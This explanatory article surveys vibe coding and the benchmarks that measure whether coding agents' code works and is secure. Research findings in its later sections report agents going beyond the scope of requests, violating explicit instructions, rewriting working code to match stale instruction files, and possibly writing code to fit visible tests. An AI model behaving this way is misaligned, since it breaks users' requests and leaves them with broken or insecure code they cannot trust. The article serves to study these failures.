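# Vibe Coding and the Security of AI-Written Code: What Repository-Level Benchmarks Measure and Find

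## What is vibe coding, and when does working code count as secure?

Vibe coding means telling an AI agent in ordinary language what a program should do and accepting the resulting code with little or no review. The person runs the program, keeps the code if it does the job, and otherwise sends the agent another message. This is a decent way to check whether software works but a poor way to check whether it is secure. A program can do everything its owner wanted and still let a stranger read files or change data, and ordinary use rarely reveals such flaws. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading, that measure both whether agent-written code works and whether it is secure.

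A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them, run commands and revise its work over many steps. According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used such agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains, which sells such tools, surveyed more than 15,000 developers worldwide and weighted their answers to match the global developer population. These figures include developers who read every line before accepting it, so they can give only an upper limit on the share of professionals who vibe code. They also exclude people who make software but are not developers.

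### Where the term comes from

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the phrase "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. O'Toole (2025) reproduced the post in full in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Karpathy was dictating requests to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. He accepted every change without reading the diffs, which show the lines each change adds and removes, and pasted error messages back without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could follow without sitting down to read it, and the idea was to "forget that the code even exists". He qualified this by calling the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

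The term spread quickly, and people began to use it more loosely. *Vibe Coding*, a review of the field by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), reports that Karpathy's post had about 4.5 million views, and Collins English Dictionary made the term its Word of the Year for 2025. By the end of February, Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who cannot program, was using it for apps he had made by typing prompts. Three weeks later, the programmer Simon Willison objected that people were applying it to any code written with AI help. His *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025) defines it as "building software with an LLM [large language model] without reviewing the code it writes". If a programmer has reviewed and tested the model's code and can explain it to somebody else, Willison considers that ordinary software development. Karpathy replied, in a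 post that Willison (2025) reposted, that definitions would take some time to settle, and that he rarely vibe coded fully himself and more often still looked at the code.

A little over a year after drawing this distinction, Willison (2026) wrote in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that it had blurred in his own work. As agents became more reliable, he admitted, he had stopped reviewing every line, even in code meant for real users. He compares this to relying on another team's service without reading its source, but notes that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. This is one programmer's account of his own habits, but it suggests that the amount of review can vary from task to task within one person's work, which makes it an awkward basis for a definition.

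### Competing definitions

Some researchers define vibe coding without reference to whether the person reviews the code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, requires only that a person state intent mainly in natural language and that a model generate and revise the code. A stricter definition, which the review traces to Karpathy, adds that line-by-line reading is reduced or absent and that the person judges the code mainly by how it behaves. The review had grounds for the looser definition, since 69 of the 157 sources it counted on how people work reported systematic checks such as automated tests, which is more checking than Karpathy described. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) likewise describes programmers who scan the code quickly and step in by hand when something looks wrong.

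Security benchmark papers mostly use the term "vibe coding" in its original sense. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as describing goals in natural language "with minimal review of the generated code". In the paper's benchmark, SusVibes, agents add features to existing software projects.

Some papers define vibe coding more narrowly. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, reserve the term for entire applications that an agent creates from scratch, and class feature work on an existing project as AI-assisted programming. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, also have full systems in mind, as opposed to autocompletion or the occasional prompt. Deng and colleagues argue that the distinction matters for security. In an established project, humans have usually decided how users log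 in and which incoming data the program may trust. An agent that starts from nothing makes those decisions too, often without human review, so flaws can enter through the design as well as through individual lines. They conclude that findings from feature tasks do not carry over to whole applications, which seems right for design flaws. Feature work is still risky for a user who never opens the files, but a score on feature tasks leaves part of the risk unmeasured.

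Another way to define vibe coding is by the share of lines the agent wrote. This is easier to measure than whether the user read the code, because reading leaves no trace in a project's files and writing often does. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded coding sessions, classifies a session as vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines the user saved to the project. Deng and colleagues set a 90% threshold in addition to their from-scratch requirement. The agent's share is only a rough indicator of whether the user neglected to check the code, since even in sessions above 99%, the most common type of user corrects the agent closely.

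Four invented cases show how far the definitions come apart:

| Case | Little or no review | Whole application from scratch | Nearly all lines by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professional has an agent write a feature for an existing program and reads every line | no | no | yes |
| A shop owner has an agent add a discount form to an existing site, tries it once and keeps it | yes | no | yes |
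| A founder has an agent build an app from nothing and pays an engineer to read all of it before launch | no | yes | yes |
| A student wrote a third of a program by hand and lets an agent add the rest, unread | yes | no | no |

The review column matters most for security, because a human reader is often the last chance to catch a flaw before the code is used. Benchmarks can meet the definition of vibe coding by design. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench), Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) even disable the tools an agent could use to consult a person, then grade whatever it submits.

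### The basic vocabulary

The model in a coding agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and SWE-agent are harnesses. A benchmark score measures the model and harness together, so a result for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet may not hold for the same model in Cursor.

The agent works on a software project stored in a repository, which holds the project's files and a history of changes to them. Each recorded change is called a commit. The history keeps every commit, so anyone can restore the project to its state before a given change, which benchmark designers often do.

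A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not intend to allow. Two public lists with similar names cover such flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw. CWE-22, for example, is "path traversal", where a program reads or writes files outside the folder it should stay in. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products, and many of its entries may share one CWE type. CVE-2025-48757, which Deng and colleagues cite, concerns sites made with the app builder Lovable. The sites' database rules let strangers reach users' data without logging in.

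Benchmarks grade code by running automated tests on it. Functional tests check that the code does what the user asked for, and security tests check that it resists a particular kind of misuse.

### An importer that works

Suppose the owner of a web application that stores documents asks an agent to add an import feature. A customer uploads an archive, such as a ZIP file, and the documents inside appear in that customer's folder. Wu and colleagues mention this kind of importer as a case where checking that the code works misses a security flaw.

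An archive stores a name with each file, and the name may include folders, as in "reports/march.txt". The simplest importer joins each name to the path of the customer's folder and writes the file there. It correctly puts the March report in a subfolder called "reports".

The problem is that, on most systems, a file name in an archive can include a step up into the parent folder. Everyday archives don't contain such steps, but someone can deliberately craft one that does. An importer that joins names to paths without checking them will follow those steps out of the customer's folder and write the file elsewhere on the server, perhaps over a settings file or the application's own code. A short check prevents this. Before writing a file, the importer works out where it would end up and refuses if that location is outside the customer's folder.

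A programmer writing functional tests for this feature might upload an archive of three documents and check that all three appear with the right contents, then try nested folders, an empty archive and a damaged one. The careless and careful importers can both pass all of these tests, and more ordinary archives would not tell them apart, because the two behave identically on any archive without upward steps. The security test needs a hostile archive, in which one name points outside the folder, and a check that no file was written there, which the careless importer fails.

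The owner who tries the new feature is in effect running a small functional test. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust in AI output said they trust it when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer. An importer seems very easy to verify because the owner can upload an archive and see whether the documents appear. The owner is also unlikely to ask for the missing check, which would require knowing about upward steps. Zhao and colleagues reproduce this situation in their task descriptions, which state the wanted function without any security guidance.

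In a benchmark result, "secure" means that the code passed the security tests the benchmark's designers chose. An importer that passes a test for one kind of misuse may still bring the server down when a tiny archive unpacks into an enormous amount of data, but it counts as secure if the benchmark has no test for that.

### Three rates

Say an agent attempts 100 tasks, each with both kinds of test. Its code passes the functional tests on 60 of them, and on 15 of those 60 it passes the security tests as well. The functional pass rate is then 60%. The joint pass rate, the share of all tasks on which the code passes both kinds of test, is 15%. Dividing the joint pass rate by the functional pass rate gives the secure share of working code:

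15 ÷ 60 = 25%

This last figure applies to a vibe coder, who discards the 40 programs that visibly fail and keeps the 60 that work. Of those 60, 45 are vulnerable, or three in four. The rate holds for tasks like those in the benchmark, which designers choose because a security mistake is plausible. In SusVibes, a human programmer had already made a security mistake in each feature. Such a figure therefore doesn't measure the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable.

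The joint pass rate and the secure share can also move in opposite directions. A newer agent might write code that works on 90 of the 100 tasks and is also secure on 18. Its joint pass rate would rise from 15% to 18%, but the secure share of its working code would fall from 25% to 20%. The user would then keep 72 vulnerable programs instead of 45.

Labels also need care, especially "SecPass". In SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues use it for the joint pass rate. In LSCBench, Wu and colleagues use it for the share of tasks on which the security tests pass, whether or not the code works, and write Func∧Sec for the joint rate. The two rates can differ widely because broken code is often harmless. For example, an importer that fails to write any files can't write one in the wrong place. If 30 of the 40 failed attempts in the first example pass the security tests for reasons like this, SecPass is 45%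 by LSCBench's definition and 15% by SusVibes's, for the same code. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and make the joint rate their main result.

Readers can also misinterpret a percentage by assuming the wrong base. Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that 57% of the solutions from SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet are functionally correct but only 11.8% are secure. The 11.8% is a share of all tasks, not of the correct solutions. About 21% of the working solutions are secure (11.8 ÷ 57), which matches their other figure, that 79.3% of the working solutions are vulnerable.

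## How well do coding agents add a requested feature to an existing project?

Vibe coders keep code that works, so the functional pass rate determines how much agent-written code gets used. Published pass rates for work on existing projects range from about 10% to about 95%. Better models account for some of that range. The rest depends on the size of the request, how precisely it describes what the tests check, and whether the agent builds on human code or its own earlier work. The best agents of late 2026 complete most single requests of moderate size, but over a series of requests they often break something that used to work and fail to detect it.

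### How researchers build a feature benchmark

Most feature benchmarks use the history of open-source projects. The designers pick a past change where a programmer added a feature and restore the repository to the commit just before it. They write a request for the feature and give it to the agent with the old code, but hide the programmer's solution and its tests.

After the agent finishes, the designers run two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the feature exists, so they check the new work. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, so they check for regressions, where the agent has broken something that used to work. An attempt usually counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes.

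One task in *Change2Task* (2026), a benchmark made from repository changes, uses Towncrier, a tool that assembles release notes from small text files called fragments. The agent must change the command that creates a fragment so that it accepts a section name, checks the name against the project's settings and puts the file in the right folder. Sixteen regression checks cover the rest of the command, including options that programmers added later. An agent fails the task if its section feature works but it breaks ordinary fragment creation.

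SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, introduced this pairing of tests, but mainly for bug repair. Each task starts from an issue, which is a problem or request reported to a project, and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change that maintainers review before accepting. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 18–22% of SWE-bench tasks are feature requests.

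Features are harder to grade than bug fixes. A fix usually changes existing code, which a test can call by name. A feature often needs new functions, and a hidden test cannot call them unless their names match the ones it uses. Benchmark designers must therefore either tell the agent which names to use or test only the program's external behavior. Features also tend to require larger changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 129 edited lines per task in their feature benchmark, *FEA-Bench*, and 38 in SWE-bench. The average was 14 in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset on which most model developers report results.

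### From single edits to whole web applications

FEA-Bench was an early attempt to measure feature work separately. Li and colleagues collected pull requests from 83 Python projects and kept those in which new functions or classes made up more than a quarter of the edited lines. Each task gave the model the pull request's text and the names and inputs of the new components. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved about 10% of the tasks. It solved 19% of those that needed one new function and 5% of those that needed three or more.

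Those scores now have mostly historical value because the models are old and did not work as agents. Each model received selected files in its prompt and wrote all its edits at once, without running anything. More than a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's answers failed before any test ran because the edits could not be applied to the files. An agent would see the error and try again.

FeatureBench tests real agents on larger tasks. Large features are often built over many commits, so a project may have no earlier version that lacks only the feature being tested. Zhou and colleagues therefore remove the feature from the finished code. They run the project's tests and record which functions each test uses. Starting from the functions that the feature's tests target, they remove the code that only those tests reach and keep whatever the other tests need. They then confirm that the reduced project fails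 the feature's tests and passes the others. In most tasks the agent must add the feature back to the reduced project, and in a smaller group it must write the same functionality with none of the surrounding code.

The removed code averages 790 lines across 16 files. The request averages 4,800 words and gives the exact name and inputs of everything the tests will call. Even so, the best agent, GPT-5.1-Codex in the Codex harness, solved 12.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% in Claude Code, although it scored 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

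Strict grading accounts for part of this. A task has about 63 tests for the new feature on average, and an attempt must pass all of them to succeed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 42% of the feature tests in an average task, so many of its failed attempts produced partly working features. When Zhou and colleagues showed agents the tests on a subset of 30 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19 instead of 6. The agent could evidently write much of the code once it knew exactly what would count as correct, though it could also have written code to fit the tests.

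*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to vibe coding, in which the user supplies neither exact function names nor a 4,800-word request. Its tasks are based on what people had built on Replit, a platform for making software with AI. They cover 15 web applications, which the agent either builds from scratch or extends. The request describes only what a user should be able to do and does not specify the technology. An AI evaluator grades the result by opening the application in a browser and working through a test plan as a user would. Its verdicts on individual steps matched those of human experts 99% of the time.

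Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct application on the first try in 46% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 42%. Adding a feature to a clean reference version of an application was easier than building one from scratch. But seven of the nine models did worse when extending an application they had written themselves.

In ViBench, the agent still receives each request complete, which rarely happens with real users. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CropChat, a set of 242 tasks rebuilt from recorded sessions, including their code changes and conversations. In 87.6% of the reconstructed tasks, the user had added, clarified or changed requirements after the opening message. Lu and colleagues merged everything that still applied at the end into a single request, so the agent doesn't have to follow a changing conversation. Even so, the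 best of 12 combinations of model and harness solved only 39.3% of the tasks. Changing the harness shifted the same model's score by up to 8.4 percentage points.

In *VibeSWEBench*, Islam, Ali and colleagues took sessions in which a user had stepped in after an agent failed, and turned them into separate tasks that include the user's written corrections. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 20.87% overall, with 36.11% on bug repair and 2.56% on building something new. All the tasks come from two server-side projects, so the results may depend heavily on the peculiarities of those projects.

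| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent receives | How it is graded | Best result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEA-Bench, Li and colleagues | 1,401 from 83 projects | Pull-request text and signatures | The project's unit tests | About 10% |
| FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues | 200 from 24 projects | Long description with exact names and inputs | Tests for the feature and for existing functions | 12.5% |
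| ViBench, Zhong and colleagues | 15 web applications, built or extended | What a user should be able to do | An AI evaluator using the application | 46% |
| CropChat, Lu and colleagues | 242 from 61 projects | One request merged from a real session | Hidden tests and a quality review by a model | 39.3% |
| VibeSWEBench, Islam and colleagues | 109 from 2 projects | Requests, some with a user's corrections | Tests that humans validated | 20.87% |

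### Where the models of late 2026 stand

Several of these results are already out of date. Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* reports that by May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of ViBench's build-from-scratch tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5%. Vaezipoor works for Georgian, an investor in Replit, and both firms helped make the benchmark. The newer figures cover 24 applications and leave out feature extension, so they do not show whether agents still struggle to add features to their own code.

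Another test of building from scratch, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), gives similar results. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026 with 83.52%, the average share of an application's tests that passed. This measure is more lenient than counting only applications that pass every test, and no model tested consistently produces such applications.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It turns parts of the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Each request asks for one change in behaviour, and the average length is about 600 words. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each completed between 93% and 97% of the requests when they worked on one at a time, starting from the developers' own code. Results on LSCBench are similar, with functional pass rates reaching about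 90%.

The wording of the requests probably helped the agents. A model wrote each request from the hidden tests. Two models then attempted every request, working from the developers' code, and together solved 78%. Models checked the rest for missing details and rewrote some of them. Finally, models from three families had to agree that each request covered what the tests required.

The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94% of the single requests in Cuadron and Gupta's test, but in *Change2Task* it solved 15.8% of 500 tasks, with three tries at each. Nearly half of those tasks were feature additions, and most of the others were bug fixes. The benchmarks differ in tasks, tools and instructions, so the gap has no single obvious cause, but neither score can be treated as the general success rate for adding a feature.

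### Breaking what already worked

People who vibe code usually ask for a feature, try it, and then ask for another, so the agent keeps building on code it wrote earlier. Cuadron and Gupta reproduced this by running their chains of requests from start to finish. Each request started a new conversation, so the agent had no memory of the earlier requests. After each request, a grader ran the hidden tests for that request and all previous ones, but the agent never saw the results.

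The models that completed about 95% of single requests finished only 51% of the chains with all tests passing. In 39% of attempts, the agent got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking anything along the way. A small error rate is enough to cause this. If an agent makes its first mistake with a probability of 4.5% at each request, its chance of completing 20 without a mistake is:

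0.955²⁰ ≈ 40%

Many of the mistakes were regressions. While working on a later request, the agent broke a previously passing test in 23% of attempts with Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest rate, and 43% with Kimi K3, the highest. Regressions were also the most common first failure in a chain. They rarely affected human-written code. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where a protected test broke, the test belonged to a feature the agent had added earlier in the same chain.

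In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added a set of decorators, which are markers above a Python function that change how it behaves. A later request was for decorators that could be stacked, so that one function could carry several. By then, the agent could no longer see the conversation in which it had written the first set. It searched the project's history for older behaviour it needed to preserve, found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that nothing depended on them. It redesigned them, and two tests from the earlier request failed.

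Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but those tests caught few of these errors. Submissions whose last test run passed still failed the hidden tests for their own request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a request tends to write tests with the same misunderstanding. Review by another model did not help much either. Seven of the ten models accepted at least 77% of the faulty implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

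A mistake makes later work harder. Requests that started from a broken state failed about twice as often as those that started from a clean one. Agent code that had passed verification, however, was almost as good a foundation as human code. The user can keep mistakes from carrying over by trying each feature before asking for the next. Telling the agent that verification had failed and giving it one round of repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59% on average. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

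These figures probably overstate somewhat how many failures were the agents' fault. When a second model re-ran the doubtful failures, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or in conflict with it. Many of the projects are small, but they all have tests written by humans, which vibe-coded projects may lack. In CropChat, 57.9% of the changes from real sessions touched no test file. Unless someone adds tests later, no automated check will show when the next agent breaks one of those features.

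### Changes nobody asked for

Some regressions happen because the agent does more than the request requires. A feature benchmark detects the extra work only when it breaks a test. An agent that adds an unwanted but working settings page loses no points, though the owner now has more code to maintain and possibly secure.

Recorded sessions give a better view of such extras. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had acted beyond the scope of the request in 10.2% of the episodes and had violated an explicit instruction in 38.3%, sometimes by doing more than was asked. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow.

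These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents overreach. Tang and colleagues could count an episode only if the developer noticed it and objected in the chat. A developer who never opens the files would miss most unrequested changes, so the sessions closest to vibe coding may have the fewest recorded episodes.

Agents can also break working code by following outdated instructions. Many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md that tells coding agents how to work there, and such files go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when the file contradicted the code, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In a small task-board program, for example, the agent replaced a list of named columns with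 plain text values, and the tests could no longer find the original list. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment, and Codex CLI stopped doing so when the researchers added one sentence telling it to follow the code.

Repeated prompting has a similar effect. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents kept receiving prompts about code that was already sound. On one set of programs, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns where it said no change was needed. GPT-5.4 removed up to 13 of its own additions per project. Karpathy's habit of asking for random changes until a bug disappears can lead to needless edits like these, any of which could break something.

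### What these tests leave unmeasured

Code that passes its tests can still make later changes harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The original developer had solved the problem once for the whole file, whereas the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later additions to the project relied on the developer's general solution, and a subsequent request succeeded on the developer's version but failed on the agent's. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that this is unusual, since verified agent code lowered the success rate on the next request by only about one percentage point on average. However, their comparison covers no more than 20 requests, and a project in use may go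 through hundreds.

Security is the largest gap in what these benchmarks measure. SWE-bench evaluates only functionality, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and the feature benchmarks take the same approach. Some projects' own tests may include security checks, but the scores do not report those results separately. ViBench's evaluator uses an application as its intended users would, which does not involve uploading a malicious file or requesting another customer's records.

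Pass-to-pass tests can miss a security regression for the same reason. Suppose the document importer from the previous section already has the check that keeps files inside the customer's folder. The owner asks an agent to support a second archive format, and the agent rewrites the importer and leaves the check out. Both formats work with ordinary archives, so unless someone has written a test with a hostile archive, the project's tests pass and the task counts as solved.

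## How did security tests grow from single functions to whole repositories?

Researchers were testing the security of AI-written code about three and a half years before the term "vibe coding" existed. The first tests used tasks a few lines long and did not check whether the code worked. Later benchmarks added functional tests, then whole applications, then real projects, but usually with tradeoffs. By the summer of 2025, the best-known benchmarks still did not test the typical vibe-coding request, which is to build a complete feature in an existing project.

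### Copilot in 2021

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Within two months, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had tested how often its suggestions were insecure (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could introduce a known type of weakness. One was a web page that removes an email address from a mailing list. The obvious solution pastes the address into a database command, so someone who types part of a command instead of an address can change what the database does (SQL injection).

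For each program, they asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions and discarded any that would not compile. About 40% of the remaining 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios in the main group. In one scenario, which closely resembles the document importer, Copilot had to unpack an archive safely in Python. All seven of its usable suggestions were open to path traversal.

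Like other benchmark figures, the 40% applies only to situations where a mistake was likely, and it is probably too low even for those. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario targeted, and they counted doubtful cases as safe. For example, if Copilot wrote code that built a dangerous database command but stopped before the line that would run it, the program passed.

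They also did not test whether the code worked, so a program that changed a record when it should have deleted it could still count as "not vulnerable". And they left out weaknesses that a reviewer can recognize only by looking beyond a single file.

### Four ways to judge security

Pearce and colleagues relied mainly on static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. They used GitHub's CodeQL and read the code themselves where CodeQL could not determine whether it was secure. Static analysis takes few resources and works on unfinished code, but it detects only the patterns in its rules. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a function that should redirect users only to a trusted website. A CodeQL rule searches for a few common but unsafe ways to check the address. It catches two insecure versions, misses two that make the same mistake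 in slightly different code, and wrongly flags a secure one.

Static analyzers can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SecurityEval, an early benchmark. The benchmark's creators found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's samples with CodeQL and in 73.84% when they inspected the code by hand.

A language model can also judge the code, including code that no rule covers. However, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A.S.E* that the verdict depends on the wording of the prompt, the model version and chance. Another team may therefore be unable to reproduce the result.

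Security tests avoid both problems by running the code on hostile input and checking what happens, so the same test works no matter how the programmer wrote the code. Peng and colleagues set a time limit to catch code that a crafted input can stall, and they run C programs under a tool that reports illegal memory access. However, experts have to write the tests, which cover only the kinds of misuse those experts thought of.

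An exploit test attacks the complete program from outside while it is running. It can expose flaws in how the program's parts interact, which a test of one function would miss. A successful attack shows that the program is vulnerable. Exploit tests tend to undercount vulnerabilities, though, because a different attack might work after one fails. They also work only if the program starts, and AI-written applications often don't.

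Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) review the field in *SoK* and describe a gradual move from static analysis to scoring by rules or models, and then to running the code. Most of the benchmarks they examined still used static checks on single functions.

### Code that does nothing is never vulnerable

Whichever method researchers use, a security score means little by itself, because an empty function passes every security test, just like the broken importer that writes no files. Testing whether a model's code works on a separate set of tasks does not solve this, because the model may do well on ordinary programming problems and still avoid or fail the security-sensitive ones.

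Peng and colleagues found that this probably happened with SafeCoder, a training method meant to make models write safer code. SafeCoder's developers measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, and found that their version of CodeLlama-7B wrote much more secure code with no loss of function. When Peng and colleagues tested both properties on the same tasks, SafeCoder training cut the share of code that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that was both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. The secure share of working code barely changed, from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all.

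### CWEval: both tests on the same function

Peng and colleagues built CWEval, published in January 2025, to prevent this kind of error. It has 119 tasks in five languages and covers 31 types of weakness. The model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, sometimes with examples, and writes the rest. The description makes clear when data comes from a user but never mentions security.

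For every task, the designers wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution. All of them pass the functional tests, but only the secure one passes the security tests. This confirms that the security tests can distinguish the secure solution from the insecure ones and that a programmer can make the function secure without breaking it.

GPT-4o passed the functional tests on 80.8% of attempts and both the functional and security tests on 50.2%, so about 62% of its working code was secure. Even with 50 tries per task, it produced at least one working and secure program on only 70.7% of the tasks, and a vibe coder would not know which of the 50 to choose.

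Newer models do better on CWEval. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published results for 32 models from seven families. Among the newest flagship models, the difference between how often code worked and how often it was both working and secure ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's code worked 94% of the time, but it was both working and secure only about two-thirds of the time. Some weaknesses hardly improved in any family. For example, nearly all the models wrote code that logs users' text without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries.

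A harness can make a larger difference than a newer model. Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini one attempt at each CWEval task. Its joint pass rate was 60.5% when it answered directly and 91.6% in the Codex harness, where it had files, a command line and a development environment. Agents may therefore be close to the maximum score on CWEval.

Its tasks are small, though, with solutions averaging ten lines by Wu and colleagues' count. Peng and colleagues kept outside libraries to a minimum so that the tests would be easy to run and translate. The model doesn't have to work out how a feature fits into a program or where untrusted data enters it.

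### BaxBench: a whole web backend

In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues moved from testing single functions to testing whole applications. The model receives a specification and must write a web backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server, stores data and answers requests. The benchmark combines 28 applications with 14 web frameworks, for 392 tasks in six languages. Functional tests check that the backend answers requests correctly, and expert-written exploits then test whether it can be attacked.

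When BaxBench appeared in February 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working backends for about 60% of the tasks, the most of any model. o3-mini had the highest joint pass rate, with backends that both worked and withstood the exploits on 35% of the tasks. Across the models, the exploits succeeded against roughly half of the working programs.

*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) gives a later joint pass rate of 53.8% for GPT-5. A harness helped much less on BaxBench than on CWEval. In Patir and colleagues' tests, the Codex harness raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's joint pass rate on BaxBench from 34.2% to 41.8%. The main obstacle was getting the backends to work. Even with the harness, only 58.2% did, and 72% of those resisted the exploits.

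These security figures are probably too favorable because BaxBench's exploits miss some flaws. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that automatically writes new tests and exploits for the same 28 applications. Among backends that passed both sets of functional tests, the new exploits flagged more than twice as many as BaxBench's did. Its creators read all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the difference. In 11 of the 28 applications, the new tests checked for the same flaw as BaxBench but more thoroughly, for example by trying more attacks. However, they lack BaxBench's explicit check for passwords stored in plain text.

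BaxBench is close to the narrower definition of vibe coding, in which the agent creates an application from scratch. The model never has to work with existing code, so the results do not show whether it would notice and reuse a security check already in a codebase.

### SecRepoBench: a hole in a real function

Shen and colleagues addressed that gap with code from real projects. They started with flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. For each flaw, they had the developers' fix and an input that crashed the unfixed version. They kept fixes that changed a single function, then removed the part of the function that the fix had changed and described the missing code without giving security advice. If a fix only added a security check, they also removed some neighboring code so that it would not be obvious what was missing.

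The benchmark has 318 tasks from 27 C and C++ projects. After the model or agent fills in the missing code, the graders build the whole project and run the developers' own tests. They then run the program on the input that crashed the old version, and count the code as secure if the program does not crash.

In the version presented in April 2026, GPT-5 had the highest joint pass rate among models working alone, at 39.3%. These models received the function and five related ones that a search had selected. Agents could explore the whole project, and the best agent, o3 in the OpenHands harness, reached 53.5%.

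Most of that gain came from more of the code working. OpenHands raised GPT-5's functional pass rate from 54.1% to 79.6% and its joint pass rate from 39.3% to 51.3%. The secure share of GPT-5's working code fell from 73% to 64%, but o3's rose from 68% to 70%. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents put function ahead of security. Another possible explanation is that the tasks a model can solve only with a harness are also harder to make secure.

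When the best agent's code worked but was insecure, the usual reason was a missing check. For example, the developers of hunspell, a spell checker, had fixed a flaw by checking that a position lay inside a word before reading the character there. The agent could read the surrounding code but left this check out, as o3 had done without a harness.

The security test is a single input that crashed one version of the code, and Shen and colleagues assume that it will also expose the flaw in code written differently. The test cannot detect flaws that don't cause a crash, such as showing one customer another customer's records. The task resembles autocompletion more than vibe coding, since a human has already chosen the function, written most of it and left a gap for the model to fill.

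### A.S.E.: web projects with known vulnerabilities

Vibe coders are more likely to build web applications than C libraries. Lian and colleagues at Tencent and several universities built A.S.E., published in August 2025, from web projects with entries in the CVE register. They narrowed more than 100,000 entries to 40 tasks, then added 80 variants with renamed variables or rearranged code so that a model could not simply repeat code it had memorized. The 120 tasks, half of them in PHP, cover four types of weakness: SQL injection, path traversal, command injection, and cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a page to run a script in another user's browser.

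The model receives a file with the vulnerable part removed, a description of what that part did, the project's README and some related files. It replies with a patch. The missing part averages 36 lines, but in half of the tasks it is 18 lines or fewer.

Lian and colleagues returned to static analysis, with separate rules for each vulnerability. Each rule specifies where untrusted data enters the project and which operation it must not reach unchecked. This approach should cause fewer errors than a general rule set, but it also limited the benchmark to flaws that static analysis tools had already detected.

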